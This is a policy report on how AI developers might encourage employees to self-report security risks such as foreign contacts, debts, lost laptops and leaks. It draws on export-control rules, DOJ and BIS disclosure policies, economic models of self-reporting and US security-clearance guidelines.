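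The most useful model is in the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern defence exports. According to Just Security, section 126.18 does not bar someone from receiving defence articles or technical data because of nationality alone. A company can screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. The rule applies to foreign organisations that receive US defence articles, so an American AI developer could borrow the method but could not use the rule to avoid a licence.

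Under this method, an engineer who left China as a child and has no ties there would raise little concern, while one born in Ohio who receives a consulting fee from a Chinese military university would raise a good deal. A check based on nationality would get both wrong. The method is still somewhat biased against staff who grew up abroad, because they are more likely to travel there and keep in touch with people. The company therefore has to consider what each contact involves, and treat a yearly visit to a parent very differently from taking money from an official.

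Like the SL5 draft, Just Security proposes deeper checks for staff with more access. The review of contacts would start with staff who use unreleased models or test them for cyberattack and weapons abilities. Travel records or a tax form might reveal some contacts, but the company would learn of most only from the employee.

A company cannot guarantee that foreign staff will keep their access, however it screens them. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, including for its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Under the arms regulations, the government's policy is to deny licences to share technical data with Chinese nationals, so their employer may have to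 keep them away from some weapons-related tests however open they have been about their contacts.

### Who receives a self-report

What happens to a disclosure depends heavily on who hears it first. The table shows how this usually works in the United States, though a company's own rules may differ. Privilege is a legal right to keep a communication out of court proceedings.

| Recipient | Who else is likely to learn of it | Privilege | Effect on access |
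|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | HR, and security if there is a risk | None | Can change duties at once |
| HR | The manager, lawyers and security, as needed | Normally none | Can lead to restrictions or discipline |
| Security team | HR, lawyers and senior managers; sometimes the government | Normally none, unless lawyers direct the inquiry | The most direct, since the team often controls access |
| Company lawyer | Anyone the company decides to tell | Usually yes, but it belongs to the company | Can lead to restrictions or discipline |
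| Health or assistance service | Normally nobody without consent, except in an emergency | Often, for counselling | Normally none without consent |
| Independent ombuds office | Normally nobody without consent, except where serious harm is imminent | Uncertain | None directly |

The company lawyer is the recipient staff are most likely to misunderstand. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege can cover what employees tell their company's lawyers. But the privilege belongs to the company, so an employee generally cannot stop it from giving the lawyer's notes to prosecutors. A careful lawyer explains this before the conversation starts. Only a lawyer the employee has engaged owes loyalty to the employee, and a company that wants candour could pay for an hour with one.

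Many employers pay for an employee assistance service, which offers short-term counselling and help with problems such as debt or addiction. Federal courts recognise a privilege for psychotherapy, and the federal appeals court covering California has extended it to unlicensed counsellors at such a service. The protection is weaker if the employer sends someone to be assessed for fitness to work, because the employer expects to receive at least some of the results.

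An ombuds office helps staff think through a problem and has no power to discipline them. It usually promises confidentiality, but in *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas* (1997) a federal appeals court refused to recognise a privilege for corporate ombuds offices. An ombuds officer can ask the security team, without naming the employee, how it would treat a late report. Telling the ombuds office normally doesn't count as telling the company, so an employee with a duty to report still has to tell someone else.

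### Why a company cannot promise full secrecy

Some disclosures oblige the company to tell outsiders. If the researcher's lost laptop held unencrypted personal data about customers, for example, California law would probably require the company to notify them. Contractors that do classified work must report certain information about cleared staff to the government. Courts and grand juries can also demand an HR officer's notes or the security team's messages. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant records, so it cannot promise to delete an engineer's admission that he kept a former employer's files.

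Companies may also gain by telling the government what an employee has told them. The Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, a page dated 21 July 2026, sets out the terms for all corporate crime except antitrust offences. Prosecutors will not charge a company that voluntarily reports its own crime, cooperates fully and puts matters right, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims. A company that cooperates and puts matters right but does not qualify for this treatment can usually expect an agreement not to prosecute and a fine 50 to 75 per cent below the bottom of the guideline range.

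Employees get no such promise because, as the law firm A&O Shearman points out, the policy applies only to companies. When the Department of Justice announced it in March 2026, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said that companies should come forward "so that we may hold accountable the individual wrongdoers". An engineer's admission could therefore help his employer avoid prosecution while giving prosecutors evidence against him.

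The company must also report within a reasonably prompt time after learning of the misconduct, and before the department finds out or an investigation is imminent, according to The Washington Times (2026). If a whistleblower has complained internally, the company can still qualify by reporting within 120 days, even if the whistleblower went to the government first. An employee who confesses to his own misconduct is not clearly a whistleblower in this sense, so a company would be unwise to rely on the 120 days. Reporting only to a regulator is generally not enough, according to the law firm Kelley Drye (2026).

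The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls on commercial technology, has separate rules. Under the regulation set out in BIS's *Voluntary self-disclosure*, disclosing a violation counts in a company's favour, and deliberately not disclosing a significant apparent violation counts against it. A company that promised an employee silence about such a violation, and kept the promise, could therefore face a larger penalty. BIS may send only a warning letter for a minor violation that the company discloses itself.

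A recent case shows what a company can gain by reporting its own violations. *Bosch Case Provides First Glimpse of NatSec Application of Department-Wide CEP* (Gonzalez and Kleiner, 2026) describes how two Bosch subsidiaries sold more than $70 million of sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei between 2020 and 2024, in breach of US export rules. Bosch told the Justice and Commerce Departments before it had finished its internal investigation. In June 2026 the Justice Department declined to prosecute, though Bosch had to give up $11.4 million in profits. The Commerce Department imposed a penalty of about $36 million, after a 50 per cent reduction for disclosure and cooperation, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The legal maximum was twice the value of the sales, or about $144 million.

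The Bosch violations arose from the company's ordinary business, whereas an AI developer is more likely to face misconduct by one employee. *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures* (Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van, 2026) discusses two closer cases, involving the biochemical company MilliporeSigma and the Universities Space Research Association. In each, employees defrauded their own organisation and caused it to break export rules. Both organisations reported themselves and avoided prosecution under the department's earlier policy. Before the Bosch decision, Fagell and colleagues doubted that ordinary commercial offenders would do as well. Bosch did, but that is one case, and the company maintained that its mistakes were not wilful.

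These incentives apply only when the company itself may have broken the law. If an engineer steals his employer's model weights, the company is the victim and can often choose whether to involve the police. Lyons says that public companies frequently keep quiet about theft because disclosure would hurt their market value. If an employee is in debt or has turned down an offer, the company has no offence of its own to report. It can therefore promise much more confidentiality to staff who disclose risk factors than to those who disclose serious breaches.

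### An engineer with gambling debts

In a hypothetical case, an engineer who works on training code owes $60,000 after a year of betting on sport. At a poker game he meets a man who says he advises investors. A week later the man offers him $15,000 to talk for an hour about how his team trains its models. The engineer has not replied and has not broken any rules, but he needs the money, and the man seems to know that.

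If he calls the assistance service, a counsellor can help him stop gambling and find him a debt adviser. She will normally tell nobody, and he will keep his access. He has good reason to value that confidentiality, because the Americans with Disabilities Act and its California equivalent exclude compulsive gambling from their definitions of disability. They would give him little protection if his employer learned of the habit and held it against him. But the company would not hear about the man who made him the offer, who may be making it to other engineers too. The counsellor could suggest that the engineer report the offer himself, or ask whether she may pass it on without mentioning the debt.

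If he goes to the security team, an officer can tell him how to refuse, warn his colleagues and contact the FBI. She will probably ask why the man who made the offer chose him, and she may learn about his debt. If the company has authorised it, she can promise that he will not be disciplined for receiving an offer or for owing money. She can also promise to tell only those who need to know and to leave the details of his gambling out of the file. She cannot promise that he will keep his access to the code while she looks into the offer, or that a court will never see her notes.

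An employee might go to the company's lawyer first because he believes that anything said to a lawyer stays secret. The lawyer should tell him at once that she represents the company. She will then almost certainly bring in the security team, so he gains little by going to her first. Her involvement may protect the company's inquiry from disclosure in a later lawsuit, but the company can give up that protection without asking him.

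His position changes if he has already taken the money and described a training method. The counsellor can usually still keep what he says confidential, but the security officer now has a breach to investigate and will have to consult the company's lawyers. If the man is a foreign national and the method counts as controlled technology, the company may have an export violation to report, and it has good reason to act before it knows all the facts. Neither the officer nor the company's lawyers can promise him leniency from prosecutors. He needs advice from his own lawyer before he describes the conversation to any of them.

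## When it pays an employee to come forward

The gambling engineer who took a stranger's money and described a training method can confess or hope that nobody finds out. If he cares only about penalties, he will compare a fairly certain penalty now with a heavier one that may never come. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1990s, mainly for polluters and other lawbreakers. Their models help explain why an employer might offer mitigation credit, and which employees the offer probably won't persuade.

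### Why lighter treatment can be worth offering

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) sets out the basic argument. In their model, an authority examines a random share of the population for a harmful act and punishes the offenders it finds. It also lets people confess to the act and accept a smaller but certain penalty. People confess if that penalty is no greater than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. When the two are equal, the average penalty for the act is the same as before, so the offer doesn't encourage more people to commit it. The authority also no longer has to examine the people who confess.

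A hypothetical company inspects a random tenth of its 1,000 laptops for copied code and cuts an offender's bonus by $1,000. A hundred people have copied code, and the company offers to take only $100 from those who admit it. In the model, all of them confess, so the company can inspect 90 laptops instead of 100 and deter copying just as well. The saving is small and would be smaller with fewer offenders. With ten, the company would save one inspection.

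A confession helps an employer much more when the employer knows that someone has broken a rule but not who. If details of an unreleased model appear in the press, the company may have to question fifty people, and one confession can end the inquiry. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the reduction in penalty for confessing should start large and become small as evidence accumulates. An employee with a 10 per cent chance of being discovered needs a 90 per cent reduction for confessing to be in their interest. If access logs later raise that chance to 80 per cent, a 20 per cent reduction is enough.

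For an AI developer, the chance to limit the damage may matter more than the cost of investigating. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) added this benefit to the theory, using the example of firms that break environmental laws. A firm that reports itself always does the clean-up that is worth doing, rather than only if the authorities catch it. Promptly reporting the lost laptop has the same advantage. The benefit is smaller when an employee has explained a training method to a stranger, because the company cannot undo the disclosure.

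Innes also found that an authority can threaten silent offenders with heavier penalties and then spend less on catching them. Employers have less room to do this, since they can do little worse to an employee than dismiss him and call the police. Kaplow and Shavell mention employers only briefly, as an example of how their argument might apply outside public law. They suggest that a firm that goes easier on staff who admit to drug use or petty theft needs to police its staff less and dismiss fewer of them. Angelucci and Han, who model employees' reports of their own corporate misconduct, describe official schemes of this kind for individuals as rare.

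### How much trust a promise needs

Kaplow and Shavell assume that the authority keeps its word, but an employee can't be sure that a company will. The rule below adds this uncertainty to their model. It is an illustration, not an established formula, and its numbers are invented.

Let S be the penalty if the company finds out, and p the chance that it does. The company promises to impose only a share k of the penalty on anyone who self-reports, and the employee puts the chance that it will keep this promise at q. If it breaks the promise, he suffers the whole penalty. Silence then costs him p·S on average, and reporting costs q·k·S + (1 − q)·S. Reporting pays if

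q·k·S + (1 − q)·S < p·S

which simplifies to

q > (1 − p) / (1 − k)

If k is 0.05, q must exceed about 0.95 when p is 0.1, and about 0.63 when p is 0.4. If k is at least p, no promise is enough, however firmly the employee believes it. The table shows how much trust an employee needs under several offers.

| Share of the penalty that remains (k) | 10% chance of discovery | 40% chance | 70% chance |
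|---|---|---|---|
| None (amnesty) | Over 90% | Over 60% | Over 30% |
| 5% | Over 95% | Over 63% | Over 32% |
| 20% | Never pays | Over 75% | Over 38% |
| 50% | Never pays | Never pays | Over 60% |

The full penalty, S, drops out of the result, so a harsher penalty does not by itself make reporting more attractive. It makes getting caught worse, but it makes a broken promise worse just as much. Under an amnesty, the trust required equals the employee's chance of escaping discovery. When that chance is high, a more generous promise achieves little. At 90 per cent, for example, cutting the penalty for those who report from 5 per cent of S to nothing lowers the trust required only from 95 to 90 per cent.

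A very generous offer may also be harder to believe. If the full penalty is 100 and the chance of discovery is 40 per cent, an employee who stays silent faces an expected penalty of 40. Suppose the company promises to impose only 5 per cent of the penalty, but the employee thinks it 60 per cent likely to keep its word and expects the full penalty if it doesn't. His expected penalty for reporting is then 43, so he stays silent. If the company promises 20 per cent and he is 90 per cent sure of it, the expected penalty for reporting falls to 28. A company with no record of treating self-reporters well may therefore do better with a modest promise that it has clearly committed itself to keep.

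Both p and q stand for what the employee believes, which may be wrong. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that some offenders keep quiet because they underestimate the chance of discovery or the size of the penalty, and others because they do not know they have broken a rule. An engineer may not realise that the method he discussed with a foreign colleague was controlled technology. Mitigation credit cannot prompt him to report it, but training in the export rules might.

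### The cost to deterrence

An employee who knows about the credit can take it into account before he breaks a rule. If the full penalty is 100 and the chance of discovery is 40 per cent, his expected penalty is 40. If confessing afterwards is certain to reduce the penalty to 5, an employee who would gain between 5 and 40 from the breach now has a reason to commit it.

Kaplow and Shavell avoid this by setting the reduced penalty equal to the average penalty for staying silent, here 40. But then the employee gains nothing from reporting that could outweigh his doubts about whether the promise will be kept. Even if he were 99 per cent sure that it would be, he would expect a slightly larger penalty for reporting than for staying silent.

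The company can make up for this doubt by offering a larger discount. If staff think there is a 20 per cent chance that it will break its word, a promise to impose only 25 per cent of the penalty brings the expected penalty for reporting back to 40. Staff are then just willing to report, and the expected penalty for misconduct is no lower than before. As the company keeps its promises and trust grows, that expected penalty falls towards 25, and the company could then reduce the discount. If staff think a broken promise is more likely than discovery, however, no discount is large enough to make them willing to report.

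Lost deterrence matters less when the company can repair the harm. Suppose ten employees a year lose laptops containing code, and each loss does 100 units of harm if the company hears of it late and 20 if it hears at once. If it hears of all ten late, the total is 1,000 units. If credit for reporting leads staff to report every loss at once, but also makes them careless enough to lose fifteen laptops a year, the total falls to 300. But if credit raises the number of employees who sell a training method from ten a year to fifteen, the company is worse off, because prompt reports undo little of the damage.

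This is a good reason to give most credit for careless breaches and little for planned ones. But the company decides which kind a breach was, usually after the employee has confessed. The researcher with the lost laptop lost it through carelessness but copied the code deliberately. If she fears that the company will focus on the copying, the credit for carelessness may not persuade her to come forward. Examples of how the company would classify common breaches would help her more than a general promise to be lenient about honest mistakes.

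A one-off amnesty for past conduct avoids most of the problem, because staff can't take advantage of it by committing new breaches. But it works only once or twice, because staff will learn to wait for the next amnesty if a company offers one every few years.

### Which offenders respond

Employees differ in how easily a company could catch them. An engineer whose every download appears in a log might face a 70 per cent chance of discovery, while the administrator who maintains the log might face only 10 per cent. If the company imposes 20 per cent of the full penalty on those who report, only the engineer has reason to come forward.

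Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, argues that a good scheme need not get every offender to report. A single penalty for all offenders punishes the easily caught too heavily on average, and letting offenders report for a lower penalty corrects this. Such a scheme is reasonable for a regulator dealing with thousands of firms, but less reassuring for an AI developer, which may worry most about the few people it is unlikely to catch.

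The problem is worst for secrets passed on in conversation, which seldom leaves a trace. If an employee puts the chance of discovery at 2 per cent, coming forward under a complete amnesty is in his interest only if he is more than 98 per cent sure that the company will honour it. Monitoring can make the copying of files more likely to be discovered, but it is much less effective at detecting leaks in conversation, so for these a company has to rely mainly on employees' consciences and their confidence that reporting will not harm them.

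Offenders also learn more about their chances of discovery after the offence, which gives them a reason to wait, as Feess and Walzl point out in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*. An employee might know that he will find out within a week whether a log recorded his breach. If it did, he faces a 70 per cent chance of discovery, and if not, 10 per cent. He thinks the two equally likely. The full penalty is again 100, and he fully trusts a promise to reduce it to 30 if he reports. If he reports today, his penalty is 30. If he waits and reports only if the log recorded the breach, his expected penalty is 20.

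A company can remove this advantage by giving less credit for late reports. If the penalty for reporting rises to 60 after the first week, his average penalty from waiting is 35, so he does better to report today. But someone who panicked, missed the first week and now sees a 50 per cent chance of discovery will stay silent for good. Raising the penalty gradually would deter fewer of these people from reporting than a deadline would, but it would also give employees less reason to hurry.

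People can also confess to a small breach to draw attention away from a large one. Kaplow and Shavell address this in a version of their model with several offences of differing gravity. Penalties for confessed offences rise with the harm done, and the authority continues to check people who admit to minor ones. Suppose the maximum penalty is 100, and the penalty is 40 for confessing to theft and 5 for confessing to a minor breach. The company then has to check about 37 per cent of people who admit to a minor breach, and 40 per cent of those who admit to nothing, so that a thief gains nothing by hiding the theft.

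In the model, an employee who confesses to something minor is therefore excused from almost no checks. Regulators have been more trusting in practice. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a study of firms that reported their own violations, found that regulators shifted enforcement away from firms that disclosed voluntarily, and that the disclosing firms that also committed to policing themselves later complied better. An employer could take a middle course by continuing its routine checks on everyone and explaining that a self-report does not trigger extra ones.

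Handling reports also takes time. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, when the authority would otherwise find only one offender in ten, self-reporting saves money only if examining a person costs more than nine times as much as processing a confession. A company that wants staff to report every unlocked screen may spend more on paperwork than it saves. Administrative costs matter much less when a quick report prevents serious harm, as with the lost laptop.

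### When penalties are not like money

The rule assumes that the company can reduce a penalty by any fraction, but dismissal can't be divided. Suppose a month without access to the models is a fifth as bad for an employee as dismissal. A company that suspends access for a month when someone comes forward has in effect set k at 0.2, even if it imposes no formal penalty, and an employee with a 10 per cent chance of discovery would do better to keep quiet. Prison sentences are hard to divide proportionally too. Kaplow and Shavell think the first year probably hurts more than a later one, in which case a tenth of the sentence would be more than a tenth of the punishment.

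Confessing can also expose an employee to more than S, because the company's promise does not bind prosecutors. If his admission could reach them, he needs more trust in the company before it makes sense to come forward. For a serious crime, perhaps no promise from an employer would be enough.

Guilt strengthens the case for reporting. If staying silent would trouble the engineer as much as a tenth of the full penalty, he would need to be about 84 per cent sure that the company will keep its promise, instead of 95. This assumes a 10 per cent chance of discovery and that 5 per cent of the penalty remains if he reports. Shame about confessing weakens the case. If it would trouble him as much as a tenth of the penalty, reporting does not pay even when he trusts the company completely. A company can reduce this shame by limiting how many people hear the confession.

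The rule also assumes that people care only about the average penalty. Kaplow and Shavell found that self-reporting appeals more to people who dislike risk, because it replaces an uncertain punishment with a certain one. For an employee who doubts the promise, reporting is also a gamble, but a smaller one. When the average penalty is the same for both choices, silence carries the higher chance of the full penalty, so a cautious employee should need slightly less trust than the table suggests. But the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in experiments in the 1970s that many people would rather gamble than accept a sure loss, and an employee like that would need more trust.

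### Why the rule does not fit risk factors

The gambling engineer had broken no rule before he replied to the stranger. A promise of lighter punishment gives someone in that position no reason to come forward, and it might suggest that debt is an offence. He is more likely to weigh the help he might get against the access he could lose and the embarrassment of explaining himself. If company policy requires him to report the offer and he delays, he breaks that rule by delaying, but being in debt is still not an offence.

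Embarrassment can keep people quiet even when they face no penalty. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, a survey of patients, found that most had withheld something relevant from a clinician at least once. The most common reasons were not wanting to be judged, not wanting to hear how harmful their behaviour was, and embarrassment. Patients in worse health were slightly more likely to hold back. Employees have at least one more reason for silence than these patients did, because an employer can suspend them from work.

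Mental illness carries its own stigma. *I Was Embarrassed to Go and See a Counsellor*, a review of research on the subject, describes people who hid a diagnosis to avoid shame and gain acceptance, and notes that others may mistake such concealment for dishonesty. An employer that discovers a hidden illness could make the same mistake and distrust an employee who hid it out of fear of stigma.

For risk factors, then, a company gains more by offering practical help than by offering leniency. If it also told staff beforehand how long a restriction on access would probably last, the engineer could judge whether the help was worth a few weeks away from the training code.

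### Why credit rarely moves a committed spy

None of these models covers espionage, but their reasoning suggests that a committed spy is the person least likely to respond to credit. A trained agent tries to avoid discovery and probably thinks it unlikely. Confessing would also end the payments or the mission, a loss the rule leaves out. Suppose he values continuing at 20, on the scale where full punishment is 100, and puts the chance of discovery at 10 per cent. Even a complete amnesty that he fully believed would not persuade him, because he would lose 20 by confessing and expect to lose only 10 by staying silent.

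*Keeping up appearances*, a laboratory study of group loyalty, offers a loose parallel. The researchers led some participants to feel detached from their group. These participants withheld more of the important information that only they had than participants who identified with the group did, and they shared useless information instead to keep up appearances. A disloyal insider might similarly report a forgotten badge and a minor foreign trip every year to seem conscientious.

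Credit for coming forward is more likely to persuade someone whom a foreign intelligence service is pressing for help and who has given it little so far. He may be frightened and want a way out, and he gains little by continuing. He may also suddenly come to think he will be caught, for instance when the police arrest his contact. A company that hopes to hear from him then needs to have published its terms already, since he is unlikely to ask about them.

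### What silence reveals

If honest employees have good reason to speak, an employer may conclude that those who say nothing are hiding something. Economists call the formal version of this idea the unravelling argument, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. It applies to people who can either prove what they know or withhold it, such as sellers who know the quality of their goods.

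In a simple example, five employees owe nothing, $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000, and their employer wants to know who owes what. If all five keep quiet, the employer assumes that each owes the average, $20,000. The two who owe less than that gain by showing their bank statements. The average among the other three is then $30,000, so the one who owes $20,000 shows his as well. That raises the average to $35,000, so the one who owes $30,000 has a reason to do the same. Only the largest debtor has no reason to speak, and the employer can infer from his silence that he owes $40,000.

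The argument holds only if everyone can prove what they say without expense or effort, and the employer knows that each of them has something to disclose and draws the right conclusion from silence. People often fail to draw that conclusion. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had one player in a simple game decide whether to disclose private information to another. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The players who withheld information generally predicted the receivers' reactions correctly, so keeping quiet was a sensible choice for them.

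An employer seldom gets that kind of feedback, because it rarely learns what a silent employee withheld. It also can't tell which employees have anything to disclose. Suppose 50 of a company's 5,000 staff receive a suspicious offer in a given year and half report it. The other 25 are among the 4,975 people who said nothing, so about one in 200 silent employees is hiding an offer.

An open refusal to answer is different because the employer can see it. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments on how people judge those who decline to answer personal questions. In one, participants chose between a job candidate who admitted to an F grade and one who ticked a box to avoid answering. Although they guessed that the second candidate's grade was higher, 89 per cent hired the one who admitted the F (*On job applications and dating websites,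 it's better to reveal than to hide*, Los Angeles Times, 2016).

This agrees with Jin and colleagues' result, since the participants did not assume the worst about the hidden grade. They held the refusal itself against the candidate, and John and colleagues found that people had less trust in those who withheld information. According to the Harvard Gazette (2016), participants preferred people who gave embarrassing answers to people who withheld theirs, even after learning that the withheld facts were less bad.

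People who hide something do not seem to expect this reaction. In another experiment, some participants imagined being employees who occasionally smoked marijuana, and 70 per cent of them chose not to answer a question about drug use. Participants playing the employer were more interested in hiring those who admitted it. An AI developer could tell its staff about this finding, which suggests some of them may be too pessimistic about how others would react to an honest answer.

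It would be unwise to promise employees much based on this study. The participants made hypothetical hiring decisions and did not have to decide whether a person in debt should keep access to model weights. They also compared an admission with an open refusal to answer, whereas an employee can often lie or stay silent and never be asked. A bad grade is also much less alarming to an employer than a payment from a foreign official.

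Some people refuse to answer because they value their privacy. Ackfeld and Güth (2023) note in *Personal information disclosure under competition for benefits* that when some people disclose, others with similar characteristics who care more about privacy may feel pressure to do the same. A company that treats every "prefer not to say" as a warning sign will wrongly suspect some of these people. It will also encourage people with something to hide to answer "no" instead, because that attracts less attention.

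## How security-clearance officials weigh a self-report

The US government has for decades made the kind of decision an AI developer faces when someone like the gambling engineer comes forward. It requires people with access to state secrets to disclose debts, foreign contacts and misconduct, then decides whether they may keep that access. Under its public rules, officials should count a voluntary report in a person's favour, but the rules don't specify how much weight to give it.

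### From questionnaire to clearance

An agency or a contractor with classified work must offer a person a job and sponsor their clearance before they can apply, according to *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire on matters such as foreign contacts, finances, drug use and police records. The agency checks the answers against credit and law-enforcement databases and may let the applicant start work on an interim clearance. An investigator then goes through the answers in more depth and often interviews the applicant and people who know them. An adjudicator, an official trained for the task, then reads the file and decides whether to grant the clearance.

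The investigator who hears an admission therefore does not decide what happens to the person who made it. This gives applicants some protection from an investigator who dislikes them, but it also means the investigator cannot reliably tell them whether, for example, an old drug habit will keep them from getting the job.

People who receive a clearance go into continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check records such as credit files and arrests. They must also keep reporting changes in their lives. The government used to reinvestigate them every five to ten years. It has ended these reinvestigations for contractors' staff, who instead submit an updated questionnaire every five years, according to *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), a notice from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. Between questionnaires, the government depends on them to report whatever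 the record checks miss.

### What people must report about themselves

The Director of National Intelligence sets clearance policy as Security Executive Agent. The main list of reporting duties is in the Agent's *Reporting Requirements for Personnel with Access to Classified Information* (2017), usually known as Directive 3. People with higher levels of access have more to report.

| | Everyone covered | Added for Secret or Confidential access | Added for Top Secret access |
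|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ties | Private travel abroad; close continuing relationships with foreign nationals; unofficial contact with foreign intelligence | Foreign citizenship or passport | Foreign business, bank accounts or property; voting abroad; adopting a child who is not a US citizen |
| Money | | Bankruptcy; debts more than 120 days late | Wage garnishment; unusual gains of $10,000 or more |
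| Attempts to obtain secrets | | Elicitation, blackmail or enticement; journalists seeking classified information | |
| Arrests and treatment | | Arrests; treatment for alcohol or drugs | |
| Home life | | | Marriage; a live-in partner; a foreign roommate for more than 30 days |

Clearance holders must report these things beforehand if they can, and otherwise as soon as possible. Those who don't may lose their clearance. They must also report certain problems they see in cleared colleagues, including excessive debt, alcohol abuse and unexplained wealth. So if someone hides a drinking problem, a colleague may report it first.

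Most items on the list are risk factors, and many, such as marriage, are innocent. The list also has gaps. If the gambling engineer held a Secret clearance, Directive 3 would not require him to report his $60,000 debt until a payment was more than 120 days late. He would have to report the stranger's offer if the stranger wanted classified information or something else that the law specifically forbids the engineer to disclose. He might not have to report an offer for a commercial training method, although it could be the greater threat to his employer.

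In July 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the government's personnel office issued the *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, which go further than earlier standards. People have three business days to report many changes to their questionnaire answers, including arrests, illegal drug use and deliberate breaches of the rules for protected information. Anyone in a sensitive position must also report a job offer from a foreign national. Prosecutors say that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI employee accused of bugging a conference room, received repeated offers of this kind, and in a sensitive government post he would have had a clear duty to report the first one within days.

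The standards also give a reason for asking people directly, which is that they can explain the context and the agency may be able to help them while it considers how the disclosure affects their access. But in the same document, ODNI tells agencies to compare self-reports with other records and, where appropriate, share them with insider-threat and law-enforcement staff, so an employee who discloses something to get help cannot keep the report from people who might act against her.

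### How credit works

Adjudicators decide cases under the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), known as Directive 4. They may grant or continue access only if it is clearly consistent with national security, and they must resolve any doubt against the person. They consider thirteen areas of concern, including foreign influence, finances, alcohol, drugs and the handling of protected information. For each area, Directive 4 lists facts that may count against someone and facts that may reduce the concern.

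Adjudicators weigh all the reliable information they have about a person, good and bad, rather than just adding up the items on these lists. They call this the whole-person concept. They ask how serious, recent and frequent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, why they did it, whether they have changed, whether anyone could use it to pressure them, and whether it is likely to happen again.

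When a problem is discovered with someone who already has access, the adjudicator should also consider whether the person reported it voluntarily, answered questions truthfully and completely, sought help where appropriate, resolved the problem or seems likely to, and changed their behaviour. Directive 4 doesn't assign weights to these factors, so an employee applying the economists' rule for when reporting is worthwhile wouldn't know what share of the penalty would remain after a self-report.

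The meaning of "voluntarily" is also unclear for people who have a duty to report. On a strict reading, someone who reports an arrest because Directive 3 requires it is only obeying an order, so the report isn't voluntary. It is more sensible to treat a report as voluntary if it comes before anyone asks, since otherwise the people with the most duties to report could earn the least credit. This distinction hardly matters for foreign contacts, because promptly complying with the reporting rules counts in the person's favour. Failing to report a foreign tie when required counts against them.

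For debt, drinking and illness, officials give credit mainly for dealing with the problem. Someone in debt can cite counselling from a legitimate source, if there are clear signs that the problem is coming under control, or a repayment plan they have started and are keeping to. Someone who drinks too much can cite satisfactory progress in treatment, if they have not relapsed after earlier treatment. For a treatable psychological condition, voluntarily entering treatment helps if a qualified professional gives a favourable prognosis. Admitting the problem is usually only the first step, and the later steps may take months.

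A cleared employee who enters treatment for alcohol has to report it under Directive 3, while one who keeps drinking and avoids both arrest and treatment may have nothing on the list to report. Seeking treatment is therefore an awkward choice, because it is likely to help in the long run but immediately brings the problem to official attention. An AI developer could avoid this by not requiring staff to report that they sought help, and asking for a report only if the problem affects their work or someone tries to exploit it.

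### Why an honest report can still cost someone their access

In the same list of factors, Directive 4 tells adjudicators to consider whether to suspend a person's access while they decide. Someone who self-reports can therefore be taken off their work before anyone has weighed the report. In the final decision, adjudicators can recommend that the person keep access with a warning, or on conditions such as extra monitoring, regular financial statements, counselling or limits on what they may see.

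Suppose the researcher whose brother lives abroad held a clearance and promptly reported the officials' visits to him. Her report would count in her favour. But signs that people from a foreign country are trying to make someone vulnerable to pressure count against that person, even if she has done nothing to invite it. If the visits continued, an adjudicator could praise her honesty and still remove her access, because reporting the visits does not end the danger she is in.

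If the researcher who lost a laptop with unreleased code on it worked under these guidelines, she could get credit for a security violation that was inadvertent and that she reported promptly, but only if there was no evidence that anyone had obtained the information and the incident did not suggest a pattern. Because she copied the code deliberately, her violation might not count as inadvertent. Officials may also excuse minor misuse of computers by someone who only wanted to work more efficiently, but she could not know in advance whether the adjudicator would consider her misuse minor.

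US law forbids agencies to grant or renew a clearance for anyone who is unlawfully using a controlled substance, and Directive 4 allows no waiver, even if the person reports the use. Officials use their judgement about past use, so candour can help an applicant who smokes marijuana only after he stops.

The courts offer little protection to someone who is denied a clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that an outside board could not review the merits of a decision to deny one.

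### Correcting an omission before and after a confrontation

People who leave something off the questionnaire can still earn credit if they make a prompt, good-faith effort to correct it before anyone confronts them with the facts. Suppose two engineers at a defence contractor each leave out an $8,000 payment from a foreign university for advice. Three weeks later, the first reconsiders and, before anyone has asked, tells her security officer and hands over the contract. The second says nothing. Eight months later, when an investigator asks whether a foreign organisation has ever paid him, he says no. He admits to the payment only when the investigator shows him the university's record of it.

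Both engineers eventually told the truth, and the payment raises the same question of foreign influence for each, but only the first meets the condition for credit. The second also gave a false answer in an interview, which raises a separate and probably more serious concern about his character. If officials denied both engineers clearance, the first could argue that her mistake was over before it could mislead anybody, while the second would have to show that he had since become more honest.

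The first engineer might still be denied clearance if the university works for a hostile country's military and she still advises it, because her candour does not remove the conflict. If the second engineer's payment was small and several years old, and he has been truthful ever since, an adjudicator might decide that he is unlikely to lie again and grant him clearance. His case is harder to judge if he volunteers the payment at the start of the interview after eight months of silence, because he has corrected the omission before being confronted, but not promptly.

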